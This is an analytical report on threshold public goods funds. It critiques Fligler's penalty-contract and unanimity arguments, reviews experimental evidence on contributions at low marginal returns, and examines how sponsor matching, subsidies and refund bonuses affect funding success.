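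Fligler's second theorem already relies on something similar. If one player chooses to cooperate more than anyone else, the contract lowers that player's choice to the level of the next most cooperative player. When each player has one unit, a lone contributor therefore keeps their money, as they would under a refund threshold of two. Two is also the smallest profitable group at the returns Fligler considers. At a return of 0.3, the smallest profitable group is four, so the equivalent protection is a threshold of four.

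The drawback of reducing the penalty is that, in a fund with a threshold of six, nobody pays a penalty if the fund fails, so failure is still a Nash equilibrium. The full penalty would remove this equilibrium, because a player who withheld would end with 0.29, while one who offered their unit would get it back and have 1.

The full penalty therefore solves the coordination problem but leaves a player who cannot contribute with 0.29 if the fund fails. A contract could do better by charging the full penalty only to players who were able to contribute, but somebody would then have to check whether those who said they couldn't were telling the truth. Fligler's reduction avoids this check because it depends only on the payoffs.

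### All ten must sign

If the contract binds whoever signs it, each player would rather leave signing to the others, just as players would rather stay out of an agreement that goes ahead without them. Fligler's solution is the strictest kind of minimum participation rule, under which the contract takes effect only if all the players sign. If nobody would contribute without the contract, a player whose signature completes it raises their own payoff from 1 to 3. If someone else has refused, signing makes no difference. (Fligler's abstract calls signing "strictly dominant", but in the usual sense it is only weakly dominant, because a signature sometimes has no effect.)

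This comparison assumes that the fund would fail without the contract, but enough players might contribute anyway to reach the threshold. If the threshold is six and exactly six players contribute, the four who withhold would have 2.8 each, which is less than the 3.0 that everyone gets under the contract. If the threshold is seven and seven players contribute, those who withhold would have 3.1 each, so anyone who confidently expected to be one of them would refuse to sign.

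Thresholds of eight and nine have the same problem, but a threshold of ten does not, because nobody can then benefit without paying. The problem is more common when returns are low. In a group of ten with a marginal return above one half, it arises only with a threshold of nine. Fligler's claim that signing is dominant is based on an original outcome in which nobody contributes, so it doesn't cover players who hope that others will pay.

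Requiring every signature also gives every player a veto. Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment with larger groups showed how often unanimity can fail, and a penalty contract does not protect the group from a player who refuses to sign on principle.

### Whose gain counts

When eight players are certain to contribute and the other two withhold, the two gain a total of 0.8 and the eight lose a total of 4.8. Fligler's view that incentives to cooperate are pointless in such a case is correct only if the eight players' loss doesn't matter.

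It makes sense to look at the two players on their own because a contract depends on consent, and only players who still have a choice can respond to an incentive. Telling them that their contributions would benefit eight other people does not give them a selfish reason to sign.

But Fligler also assumes that players can make side payments, and uses this assumption to define a strong equilibrium. The eight fixed players may be able to make them too, since a law or an earlier commitment can fix what a player contributes without stopping that player from paying somebody else. If so, they can easily afford to compensate the other two. Suppose each of the eight pays 0.15, and the two share the 1.2 equally. If the two then contribute, they end with 3.6 each instead of 3.4, and the eight end with 2.85 each instead of 2.4.

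The payments would need their own agreement, since each of the eight would prefer the other seven to pay. Some benefits of a fund also cannot be turned into money, as Fligler acknowledges. Compensation may therefore fail in practice, but the eight have good reason to want the other two to contribute, and enough at stake to pay them to do so.

Fligler also judges the contract by two standards. The reduced penalties are meant to ensure that no player who signs ends up worse off than in the original outcome, where nobody contributes and everyone has 1. The last two players meet this standard, since each has 3.0 under the contract. They are worse off only compared with the 3.4 each would get if they both withheld and the other eight still paid. The right comparison depends on why the eight are paying.

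| Why the eight contribute | Each of the other two gets with the contract | Each gets if one of the two refuses to sign |
|---|---|---|
| A law obliges them to | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| They signed a contract that binds them whatever the others do | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| They signed a contract that needs all ten signatures, and would not contribute without it | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In the first two rows, the eight contribute regardless of what the last two do, and Fligler is right that the two should refuse. In the third row, the eight contribute only because all ten have signed. If the two refused, they would lose those contributions and each be worse off by 2. Treating the eight contributions as fixed overlooks this loss.

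### Before or after the restriction

Even a law that will oblige eight players to pay doesn't settle the matter if nobody yet knows which eight. Suppose the ten towns planning a flood barrier know that a law will name eight of them, and that each town is equally likely to be left out. Without a contract, the eight will have 2.4 each and the other two will have 3.4 each. A town's expected payoff is

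0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 2.6

With the contract, all ten towns contribute and each has 3.0. If they care only about their expected payoffs, they should all sign before the law names the eight. Once it has, the two left out would rather not have signed.

Their regret is not by itself an objection to the contract. People who buy insurance and never make a claim would also have been better off without it, but buying it may have been sensible at the time. Similarly, a town that signs the contract gives up 0.4 if it is left out, in order to gain 0.6 in the more likely case that it is not. The contract should be judged by whether all ten towns consented before they knew which case would apply to them.

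The towns may know more than that, and if so, Fligler's concern is a serious one. A town expects 2.4 plus its probability of being left out, so it prefers not to sign if it thinks that probability is above 60 percent. A small town might have good reason to expect an exemption. The contract needs every signature, so that town's refusal would cancel it for the other nine.

Players who expect to become unable to pay may also refuse to sign a contract with full penalties. This risk is small if players rarely become unable to pay and do so independently, but much larger if a single budget cut could affect most of the group. The reduced penalty and a refund threshold of at least four would protect those players from ending below 1, but neither would persuade a town that expects the law to make everyone else pay. Such a town would have to be paid to sign, or the contract would have to go ahead without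 it.

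## What people do when returns are low

If players care only about their own money, nobody should contribute to a fund without a threshold, whether the marginal return is 0.3 or 0.7. But people in experiments usually start by contributing at least a quarter of their money. How much they give depends on the return, the size of the group and what they expect the others to do.

Returns below one half are common in laboratory experiments. *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) lists six earlier studies of how group size affects contributions. These studies include eleven pairings of a group of experiments with a return, and six of the eleven returns are below one half. *Using the Strategy Method and Beliefs to Explain Group Size and MPCR* (Gächter and Marino Fages, 2023) notes that most studies of people who match the contributions of others use 0.4 or 0.5. Both values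 fail Fligler's condition, though 0.5 only just fails it. So a good deal of what economists know about voluntary cooperation comes from games that fail the condition.

### Ten players at a return of 0.3

Experimenters have often run the ten-player example without its threshold. Nosenzo and colleagues list three sets of experiments with ten players and a return of 0.3. Average contributions over all rounds in these sets were between 26 and 34 percent of the players' money.

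If ten players with one unit each behaved like this, the fund would hold about three units and the group would gain about 6 of a possible 20, a little less than the 8 it would gain from a binding agreement among four players. Anyone who put in their whole unit would end with only 0.9, less than they started with.

One of the three sets comes from Isaac and colleagues, who ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students. Most of the experiments lasted for weeks, and students logged on every few days to make a decision, earning up to three points towards their course grade instead of cash. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. In groups of a hundred, 35 to 45 percent of the players missed each of the later rounds, so the averages may understate what people were willing to give. Three groups of forty who played for cash in a single session did contribute more than the groups who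 played for course credit.

Contributions nearly always fall as a game goes on. The usual explanation is that players learn either that withholding earns them more or that others are giving less than they are. Isaac and colleagues also had groups of ten play much longer games for cash at a return of 0.3, and contributions fell more slowly when the game was longer. In two groups that played 40 rounds, contributions fell from 57.5 percent to 6.8 percent. In one group that played 60 rounds, they fell from 51 percent to 19.2 percent. This difference is hard to explain if players simply need a certain number of rounds to learn.

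Players may instead contribute early on to encourage the others, and stop when too few rounds are left for them to benefit from this. That can't explain all contributions, because some people still contribute in the last round. The 60-round result also comes from a single group, whose members had all taken part in several earlier experiments.

### Is there a drop at one half?

If Fligler's boundary described behaviour, contributions should be clearly lower at returns below one half than at returns above it, whatever the size of the group. The table gives average contributions at a return of 0.3, where the smallest profitable group (k*) has four members, and at 0.75, where it has two.

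| Experiment | Players | Return of 0.3 | Return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 4 | 11% | 65% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 8 | 23% | 49% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 4 | 18% | 43% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 10 | 26% | 44% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 40 | 44% | 39% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 100 | 40% | 38% |

The higher return made a large difference in small groups but none in groups of forty and a hundred. A return of 0.3 seems to discourage people from contributing only when four players are a large part of the group. In a group of four, all of them must contribute fully if every contributor is to gain, so one player who withholds prevents the other three from gaining. In a group of a hundred, four full contributors can gain even if the other 96 withhold.

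The comparison between returns of 0.3 and 0.75 is coarse. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) describe a 2007 experiment by Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe that also included a return of 0.5. In groups of four, raising the return from 0.3 to 0.5 had a strong effect on contributions, and raising it further to 0.75 had a rather small one. Nothing in these results points to a drop in contributions at 0.5, though an experiment with returns of, say, 0.45 and 0.55 would be a sharper test.

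Nosenzo and colleagues had 364 students play ten rounds in groups of different sizes. At a return of 0.75, players in every group size began by contributing between 71 and 77 percent, but contributions fell faster in the larger groups. Over the ten rounds, pairs averaged 72 percent and groups of eight averaged 49 percent. At a return of 0.3, the larger groups contributed more from the first round, when groups of eight contributed 52 percent and groups of four contributed 40 percent.

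They think a larger group has two opposite effects. Each contribution benefits more people, which makes contributing more attractive, but cooperation is harder to sustain. The second effect shows up only when there is a good deal of cooperation to lose. By the last round at 0.3, almost none was left in either group size (2.7 percent and 0.3 percent).

### Returns of a few cents

Mancur Olson's claim about large groups is about returns much lower than 0.3. To test it, Weimann and colleagues linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to a hundred people could play together, and 5,160 people took part. Each player had 120 cents in each of ten rounds. In the largest groups, each euro put into the fund paid every member two or four cents.

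The table lists the thirteen versions of the game that Weimann and colleagues ran across the linked laboratories, ordered by the share of the group that has to contribute before contributors gain. Each version had eight groups. The table also draws on an earlier version of their paper.

| Players | Return | k* | k* as a share of the group | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
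| 40 | 0.12 | 9 | 23% | 42% | 18% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 26 | 26% | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| 60 | 0.06 | 17 | 28% | 40% | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.12 | 9 | 30% | 37% | 15% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.06 | 17 | 43% | 36% | 7% | 19% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 26 | 43% | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 51 | 51% | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 17 | 57% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 5 | 63% | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 26 | 65% | 35% | 5% | 16% |
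| 20 | 0.06 | 17 | 85% | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 51 | 85% | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 26 | 87% | 26% | 4% | 10% |

People contributed in every version, although every return was far below one half. Groups of a hundred with a return of 0.04 gave 23 percent on average, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 27 percent that groups of eight gave with a return of 0.25. Olson's prediction that large groups with tiny returns will provide almost nothing is wrong for these games.

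Small changes in the return still had large effects. In groups of a hundred, halving the return from four cents per euro to two reduced average contributions from 23 to 13 percent. Isaac and colleagues also ran groups of forty with a return of 0.03, where k* is 34, or 85 percent of the group. Contributions in those groups declined substantially, reaching zero by the last round in the one group that played for cash. These results fit the bottom of the table fairly well.

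Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a public good in the same way as small ones. This is fair for the first few rounds, but after ten rounds, groups of sixty or a hundred with a return of 0.02 or 0.04 were contributing between 3 and 8 percent, which would have left a fund that needed regular payments close to empty.

### Two ways to predict the first round

The first round matters because players have seen nothing yet, and because groups that start high tend to stay ahead. In an analysis from 2014, Weimann and colleagues argue that first-round contributions depend on how far the return lies above the lowest one at which the group gains. That lowest return is 1/n, so the distance is

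d = m − 1/n.

Their reasoning is that many people will contribute if they think others will too. The larger the distance, the more obvious it is that everyone benefits from cooperation, and the more confident players can be that the others have noticed. Once the benefit is obvious to everybody, increasing the distance further should make little difference.

The distance is 0.01 both for a hundred players with a return of 0.02 and for twenty players with a return of 0.06. Average contributions over all rounds were almost the same, at 13 and 12 percent, as the distance predicts. But they differed more in the first round, which the idea was originally meant to explain, at 32 and 25 percent.

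The share of players in the smallest profitable group would have predicted that difference, since it is about half in the groups of a hundred but 85 percent in the groups of twenty. Davis and Holt had already proposed this share as an explanation of contributions. It is closely related to the distance d. If 1/m players are just enough to break even, then d is m times the share of the group that can withhold. Weimann and colleagues compare the two measures across their 104 groups, and the table gives the percentage of the variation between groups that each measure accounts for.

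| Measure | First-round contributions | Contributions over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even group's share, straight line | 35% | 52% |
| Distance, straight line | 24% | 49% |
| Break-even group's share, curve | 38% | 53% |
| Distance, curve | 35% | 63% |

The distance is clearly the better predictor of contributions over the whole game if its effect is allowed to level off, as their argument implies it should. For the first round, the smallest profitable group predicts contributions at least as well. The evidence doesn't decisively favour either measure, and a return of one half has no special role in either. With ten players and a return of 0.3, the distance is 0.2, more than in any of the thirteen versions in the table. Contributions there are about 30 percent, no higher than the highest in the table, so the effect does seem to level off.

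### Preferences or expectations

A higher return could raise contributions by making people more willing to cooperate, or by making them expect more cooperation from others. Comparing average contributions can't separate these two effects. Gächter and Marino Fages measured both people's willingness to cooperate and their expectations of others.

In the first study, 936 people in Britain aged 18 to 25 took part online. Each had ten tokens and first filled in a table with how much they would contribute if the others gave an average of zero tokens, one token, and so on up to ten. The entries could affect their pay, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. They then played the game once in the ordinary way and said how much they thought the others would give. A second study with 600 people compared groups of three with groups of thirty.

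The tables hardly changed with the return or the group size. About four people in five would give more if others gave more, and only about one in twenty would give nothing no matter what others gave. The following results for the ordinary game are calculated from the paper's regressions.

| Study | Players | Return | k* | Expected from others (tokens) | Own contribution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
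| First | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| First | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| First | 9 | 0.4 | 3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| First | 9 | 0.8 | 2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Second | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Second | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Second | 30 | 0.04 | 26 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Second | 30 | 0.08 | 13 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that a higher return increases contributions mainly by raising expectations. The results for groups of three fit this explanation well. It is less convincing for groups of nine, where doubling the return raised contributions by 0.6 tokens but expectations by less than 0.2. Something besides expectations must have raised contributions in those groups, although the effect that remains after accounting for expectations and the tables is small and mostly not statistically significant.

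Expectations also help explain why contributions decline. If most people try to match the others but give slightly less than they expect the others to give, the average falls as they see one another's choices. In the 2014 analysis, Weimann and colleagues report that contributions fell less when players were not told what others had given.

Most people who contribute little when returns are low would contribute more if they could count on others to contribute. Someone designing incentives could provide that assurance through an agreement or a threshold with a refund, without changing the return.

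### Success with a threshold

When a fund has a threshold, the success rate (how often groups reach the threshold) is more informative than the average contribution, which can be misleading. A group that offers five units towards a threshold of six has contributed generously by the standards of these experiments, but it gets nothing.

In the ten-player example, a group with exactly six contributors gains 12, about twice what the usual contributions bring without a threshold. A threshold of six is therefore an improvement only if groups reach it more than half of the time. They may not, since players have to offer about twice as much as they usually give without a threshold.

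Thresholds seem to make people contribute more. Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter, in *Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems*, describe a laboratory experiment, still in progress, with 624 participants. The experiment compares a linear fund with versions that have a threshold, and in some of these the players also suffer a loss if they miss it. People contributed more with a threshold than without one, and more still when missing it led to a loss. Personal norms and perceived incentives differed a lot between the versions but predicted behaviour about equally well in all of them.

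Higher contributions do not guarantee a better result: in an experiment by Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, imposed thresholds often made matters worse. Averages also hide differences between groups. In *Success rates in simplified threshold public goods games*, Feige (2015) reports that some groups reach the threshold consistently while others end up contributing nothing. A success rate of 50 percent could therefore mean that every group succeeds half of the time, or that half of the groups always succeed. An organiser who runs a fund only once would see little difference, but if the fund is repeated, the second pattern permanently leaves half of the groups with nothing.

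Groups can also take many rounds to settle. Feige notes that contributions fell to zero within ten rounds in threshold experiments that Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker published in 1989. By contrast, Cadsby and Maynes found in 1999 that 14 rounds were often too few for groups to settle on an equilibrium, and extended their games to 25.

Players also need to know where the threshold is. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* cites work by Barrett and Dannenberg from 2012 and 2014, which found that uncertainty about the threshold greatly reduces a group's chances of success, much as theory suggests.

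The evidence on whether the description of the fund affects cooperation is mixed. *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games* (Schuch, Nhim and Richter, 2025) reports an experiment in Cambodia that presented the choice either as producing something good or as avoiding something bad. Groups cooperated more, and reached the threshold more often, when the description was positive. Spiller and Bolle found no such effect in games where each player could contribute either a fixed amount or nothing. If the effect is real in some settings, it probably works through expectations, which Schuch and colleagues found to play a noticeable part.

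### Step returns and refunds

In 2000, Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks published the best-known attempt to explain why some threshold funds succeed, a comparison of earlier experiments. Feige reports that they identified the step return (the good's total value divided by the threshold) as one of the main explanations.

In a fund that grows with each contribution, the step return equals the multiplier, a. When the fund just reaches a threshold of t, the good is worth mt to each of n players, so the step return is nmt/t = nm = a. The ten-player fund therefore has a step return of 3 whatever the threshold. Fligler's condition would require a step return above 5 in a group of that size. In Marks and Croson's own 1998 experiment, five players had a step return of 2, which also falls short of the 2.5 that the condition would require there.

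Feige models how the step return might affect success. Each player either pays an equal share of the threshold or pays nothing, and the group succeeds only if everyone pays. Without a refund, a player should pay if the chance that all the others will pay is greater than 1 divided by the step return. With a step return of 3, that chance must be more than one-third. This requires being about 88 percent sure of each other player in a group of ten, but only 33 percent sure in a group of two.

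Feige then assumes that success is less likely the more confident players need to be. The predicted chance of success without a refund is

1 − (1 / step return)^(1/(n − 1)).

| Players | Step return of 2 | Step return of 3 | Step return of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 21% | 31% | 45% |
| 10 | 7% | 11% | 18% |

These figures are predictions, not experimental results. They suggest that a higher step return helps but can't make up for the difficulty of relying on nine other people. With ten players, doubling the step return from 3 to 6 raises the predicted success rate by only 7 percentage points.

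Refunds could help more. If the organiser returned half of each contribution after a failure, the predicted chance of success for ten players and a step return of 3 would rise from 11 to 16 percent. It would rise to 29 percent with a 90 percent refund and to 45 percent with a 99 percent refund. Feige intends the model for funds with a partial refund or none, because with a full refund a player who offers a share has nothing to lose, and the formula then predicts certain success. The steep rise as the refund approaches 100 percent suggests that a small deduction, such as a handling fee, could greatly reduce the chance of success.

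The model may be too pessimistic because it treats the safer, risk-dominant choice as more likely. Spiller and Bolle tested this idea in games where the threshold required every player to contribute. They firmly rejected risk dominance as a description of what people did, and found moderate support for the rival idea that players choose the equilibrium with the highest payoffs.

Bolle reaches the same conclusion about risk dominance in games with thresholds of one to four contributors. When all four had to contribute, the results clearly contradicted risk dominance. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's selection theory did better, but it explained only 40 percent of decisions in the versions where players were almost alike. Spiller and Bolle add that no theory in which all players are the same can describe what they observed. This fits the experiments on agreements, where a minority of players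 behaved quite differently from the rest.

A threshold that requires everyone to contribute may therefore work better in practice than the theory of cautious players suggests. But the evidence comes from small groups, and one person who refuses is enough to keep a group from reaching such a threshold. If 5 percent of people give nothing regardless of what others do, as in Gächter and Marino Fages's first study, a random group of four has an 81 percent chance of containing no such person, and a group of ten has a 60 percent chance.

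### The last two players in the laboratory

These experiments all measure whether people contribute, but Fligler's claim is about whether players in a restricted game would want an incentive that makes them contribute. People can contribute to a fund without wanting to be required to, and they might refuse to contribute alone but gladly accept a rule that applied to everybody. High contributions at a return of 0.3 therefore don't refute Fligler's claim, and low contributions wouldn't confirm it.

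The contribution tables of Gächter and Marino Fages come closest to a test, because they hold the others' contributions fixed and use returns of 0.4 and 0.8, one on each side of one half. Most participants gave more when the others gave more, to almost the same extent at both returns, whereas self-interested players would have given nothing regardless of what the others gave. If Fligler's last two players behaved like most of these participants, the certainty that eight others would pay would make them more willing to contribute, not less.

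The experimental result might not carry over to payments required by law. The other players in the experiment chose what to give, and people may feel less need to match a payment that somebody else was forced to make. The tables also cover only cases where one player at a time is free to choose, so the boundary of one half, which concerns pairs, does not apply.

None of the experiments described here fixes some players' contributions, leaves two others free to choose, and tests returns both below and above one half. A simple experiment could do this with groups of four players who have ten tokens each. The experimenter could commit two players to contribute everything and let the other two vote on a rule that binds them both.

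| What the two free players do | Each gets at a return of 0.4 | Each gets at a return of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute everything | 16 | 24 |
| Both withhold everything | 18 | 22 |

If the two care only about their own money, they should reject the rule at 0.4 and accept it at 0.6. If they also often accepted it at 0.4, it would probably be because they cared about the two committed players, who would each have 16 tokens instead of 8.

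## What outside money can change

Agreements and penalty contracts need players who are willing to bind themselves, but an outside sponsor, such as a government or a charity, can change the payoffs without the players' agreement. It can add money to the fund, match what the players contribute, subsidize contributors, or promise them a bonus if the fund misses its threshold.

### Raising the return above the threshold

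Once the ten players' fund has passed six units, anyone who adds another unit loses 0.7. Money that the sponsor puts straight into the fund doesn't change this, because contributors and withholders benefit from it equally.

With a match of ρ, the sponsor adds ρ units to the fund for every unit a player contributes, so each contributed unit returns 0.3 × (1 + ρ) to every player. This effective return exceeds one half when ρ is above 0.67, and any two players then gain by contributing together. Contributing becomes best for each player individually when the return exceeds 1, which requires a match above 2.33.

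A subsidy goes to the contributor, not the fund, and must exceed 0.7 per unit to make contributing the best choice for an individual. For a pair contributing together, 0.4 per unit is enough, because their two units already return 0.6 to each of them.

The table, calculated for this report, shows what each incentive costs at these minimum rates if all ten players contribute. The group's gain is its total minus the 10 units it has when the fund is empty.

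| Incentive per unit | Who gains by contributing | Sponsor pays | Group gains | Gain minus sponsor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match of 0.67 | Any pair together | 6.7 | 40 | 33.3 |
| Match of 2.33 | Each player alone | 23.3 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Subsidy of 0.4 | Any pair together | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| Subsidy of 0.7 | Each player alone | 7 | 27 | 20 |

Matching does better in the last column only because the sponsor's money also triples in the fund. The players' ten units add 20 in every row. The subsidy is a much cheaper way to change what players do, since a contributor receives all of it but only 0.3 of each matched unit. The group could even raise the 7 units itself through a form of penalty contract, collecting 0.7 from everyone in advance and returning it to those who contribute.

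A match just above 0.67 meets Fligler's condition, but each player would still rather withhold when deciding alone, so the players also need an agreement. The match could make that agreement smaller. In the fund without a threshold, a match of 0.7 reduces the stable agreement from four members to two. The group then gains 8.2 instead of 8, so the sponsor pays 1.4 for an improvement of 0.2. Players in the laboratory mostly formed larger agreements than this theory predicts, so the match might do better in practice. Still, raising the return above one half is a doubtful goal for a sponsor unless it also makes contributing individually worthwhile.

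### Players with unequal amounts

Outside money can also help a fund reach its threshold. The ten-player fund doesn't need it, since contributions from any six players are enough. Finding a workable set of contributors is harder when players have different amounts to give.

Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, study a growing good of this kind. Each player contributes everything or nothing, like residents deciding whether to give a collection to a new town museum. A set of contributors is a successful equilibrium if it meets three conditions:

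- Their total reaches the threshold.
- The total is large enough for every contributor to get back at least what they gave.
- The total is small enough for every contribution to be decisive.

These conditions can prevent rich and poor players from funding a project together. In one example, the threshold is 12 and the marginal return is 0.35. Ten players have 2 units each and five have 5 units each. Six of the poorer players can fund the project, and so can three of the richer ones. No mixed group can, because a richer player recovers 5 units only if the total is at least 14.3, while a poorer player's contribution is decisive only if the total is below 14.

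Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether any successful equilibrium exists is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of contributors, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a set that works in every case, and such a method would also solve many other hard problems. Their proof shows that a fast method would solve the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same number of entries and the same sum.

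They suggest that this is why large groups may struggle to cooperate, but the result is weak evidence about ordinary funds because it concerns the hardest cases. If all amounts are whole numbers and not too large, a computer can find the answer by checking each possible total. The problem is also easy if the threshold is high enough for every player to recover their contribution once the fund reaches it. Then a successful equilibrium exists whenever the players have enough money between them, and you can find one by adding contributors from the richest down.

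Finding the smallest sum a sponsor must add is at least as hard as deciding whether the players can succeed by themselves, since the sum is zero exactly when they can. Chen and colleagues therefore give two algorithms that approximate this sum, one for direct investment and one for matching. The first tries a series of possible totals. For each, it picks out the players who would both gain and be decisive, and adds them from the richest down until the next one would overshoot. The sponsor covers the remaining gap, and the algorithm keeps the cheapest result. The cost is never more than the true minimum or the largest single contribution, whichever is greater. The matching algorithm works similarly and has the same cost limit, provided that some allowed match can succeed and the sponsor may match at rates up to one for one.

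### Why matching can cost less than direct investment

Suppose a project has a threshold of 11, and three players have 3 units each with a marginal return of 0.2. Nobody will contribute unless the fund reaches 15, the point at which each player gets back the 3 units they gave up (0.2 × 15 = 3).

If the sponsor adds 6 units directly to bring the total to 15, any one player can withdraw and leave 12 in the fund. The project still goes ahead, so everyone prefers to withdraw. Asking the players for less doesn't work either, so the sponsor has to pay the full 11.

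If the sponsor instead promises two-thirds of a unit for every unit contributed, the same 9 units from the players attract the same 6 from the sponsor. But a player who withdraws now takes away 5 units, their own 3 and the 2 that matched them. That leaves 10, the project fails, and the player has no reason to withdraw. (At exactly 15 the players only break even, so a cautious sponsor would add slightly more.)

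The general result follows from the same comparison. Any direct investment that produces a successful equilibrium can be turned into a match with the same cost and the same total, and the match makes each contributor's departure more damaging. Matching therefore never costs more than direct investment and sometimes costs less. The paper's abstract makes the slightly stronger claim that the cost "can always be smaller", which the proof doesn't establish. The result also excludes match rates so high that each player does best by contributing, such as those above 2.33 in the ten-player fund. Chen and colleagues consider such rates unrealistic, although only these rates would bring in contributions beyond the threshold.

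Outside money can also destroy existing cooperation. In another of their examples, three players with 4 units each and a return of 4/11 face a threshold of 9. All three contribute, because they can't reach the threshold otherwise and each gets back about 4.4. If a sponsor adds 2 units, any two players can reach the threshold, so the third withdraws. The fund then holds 10 units, which return only 3.6 to each of the remaining two, less than the 4 each put in, so they withdraw too. Using the same 2 units to match the players' 12 would also fail, because two players' contributions and their match would total 9.3, still above the threshold.

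A sponsor can avoid this by not counting its own money towards the threshold. In the ten-player fund, if the sponsor's 2 units count towards the threshold of six, they replace two players' contributions, and the group ends with 24 instead of 22. If the sponsor adds the 2 units only after six players have paid, the group ends with 28.

### A bonus for contributors to a failed fund

A plain refund protects contributors from loss but gives them no reason to make an offer that they expect to fail. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, adds a bonus to the refund. An organiser asks people to sign a contract with a fixed price. If enough people sign, they pay and the organiser provides the good. If too few sign, they pay nothing and the organiser gives each of them a bonus.

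Suppose a sponsor promises 0.1 to each contributor if the ten-player fund falls short of six units. When three players have offered to contribute, a fourth who joins them ends with 1.1 instead of 1. A fifth gains the same amount, and a sixth ends with 1.8 because the fund then succeeds. Another player always gains by joining when there are fewer than six offers, so failure is no longer an equilibrium. If players don't randomise, every equilibrium has exactly six contributors, and the sponsor pays nothing.

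The promise works even though nobody collects on it. Tabarrok compares it to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run and so never have to pay out. Any bonus above zero is enough, as long as signing takes no time or trouble.

The bonus is paid only if the fund fails, so the seventh player still loses 0.7 by contributing. A sponsor who wants more contributors must also raise the threshold. At a threshold of eight, the group ends with 26. At ten, a player who contributes gets 3 if everyone else does and 1.1 if anyone doesn't, compared with 1 for withholding. Contributing is then a dominant strategy, which is why the contract has "dominant" in its name. With any lower threshold, each player still hopes that others will contribute enough to meet it.

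If the threshold is ten and one player can't or won't contribute, the sponsor owes nine bonuses, or 0.9 units in all. This is far less than the 7 units the subsidy costs, but the group also loses the good.

Even at lower thresholds, the sponsor will sometimes have to pay if players can't arrange who contributes. When groups form at random from a large population and the threshold is six, a bonus of 0.2 raises the share of people who contribute from 52 to 56 percent and the success rate from 42 to 54 percent. The sponsor pays about 0.4 per group on average.

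### How large the bonus can be

When players can choose how much to give, the bonus needs to reward larger offers. In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014), each contributor's bonus is proportional to their offer. Players compete for larger bonuses by raising their offers, and as a result the fund reaches its threshold.

The size of the bonus matters, as Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight example shows. The light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. With a plain refund, one of them may pay as much as 0.6. Suppose they would also share a bonus of 0.1, in proportion to their offers, if those offers fell short. A neighbour due to pay 0.6 would gain nothing from the light but could collect almost 0.06 by offering slightly less. Neither will now pay more than about 0.55, so the bonus rules out the most unequal splits.

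With a total bonus of 0.2, the only acceptable split is 0.5 each. With a larger bonus, the neighbours would rather fall just short of the threshold and take the bonus. The limit of 0.2 is the light's net value to the pair, 1.2 − 1. This matches the general condition in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, an experimental study by Timothy Cason and Zubrickas. The theory predicts that the group always provides the good as long as the total bonus is no larger than the good's net value.

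### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested proportional bonuses in groups of ten students. Two projects of fixed size competed for contributions at the same time. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own value. Groups had two minutes to raise the money and could watch the totals rise.

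The average student valued a project at 60, or 0.2 for each dollar of the target. This is far below one half, but every project was worth more to the group than it cost.

| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Average bonuses paid per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86.2 | 0 |
| 20%, for any contribution | 60.5% | 29.0 | 21.4 |
| 20%, for contributions in the first minute | 67.0% | 49.8 | 12.8 |

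Both bonuses significantly increased the success rate, though the difference between the two could be chance. The smaller shortfalls also fit the theory. Without a bonus, some projects never got going, and 22 percent of students gave nothing to the projects that failed, compared with about 8 percent under either bonus. Earnings were also more equal with a bonus, but the difference was significant only when the bonus covered the whole two minutes.

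In theory, sponsors never pay these bonuses, but here they often did, mainly because students waited for one another. *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019) points out that a bonus that doesn't depend on timing lets everyone delay until the deadline. In the experiment, most projects reached a point where one student could profitably contribute the remaining amount. The median time to reach that point was 110 seconds when the bonus covered the whole two minutes, which left only 10 seconds to act, and 58 seconds when it covered only the first minute.

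The early bonus also roughly covered its own cost. If a project cost 273 and the organiser kept the rest of the money raised, they would earn an average of 16.4 per project after paying bonuses, compared with 15.4 without a bonus. That difference is too small to mean much. The full-time bonus, however, would reduce the organiser's earnings to 3.1.

Smaller bonuses had less effect. An early bonus of 10 percent brought the success rate to 49 percent, and a flat bonus of 3 dollars for giving at least 30 brought it to 50 percent. Doubling the flat bonus to 6 dollars raised the rate to 63 percent. Only four groups tested each of these versions, but the pattern suggests that a token bonus is too weak in practice, even though it should be enough in theory when everyone knows the payoffs.

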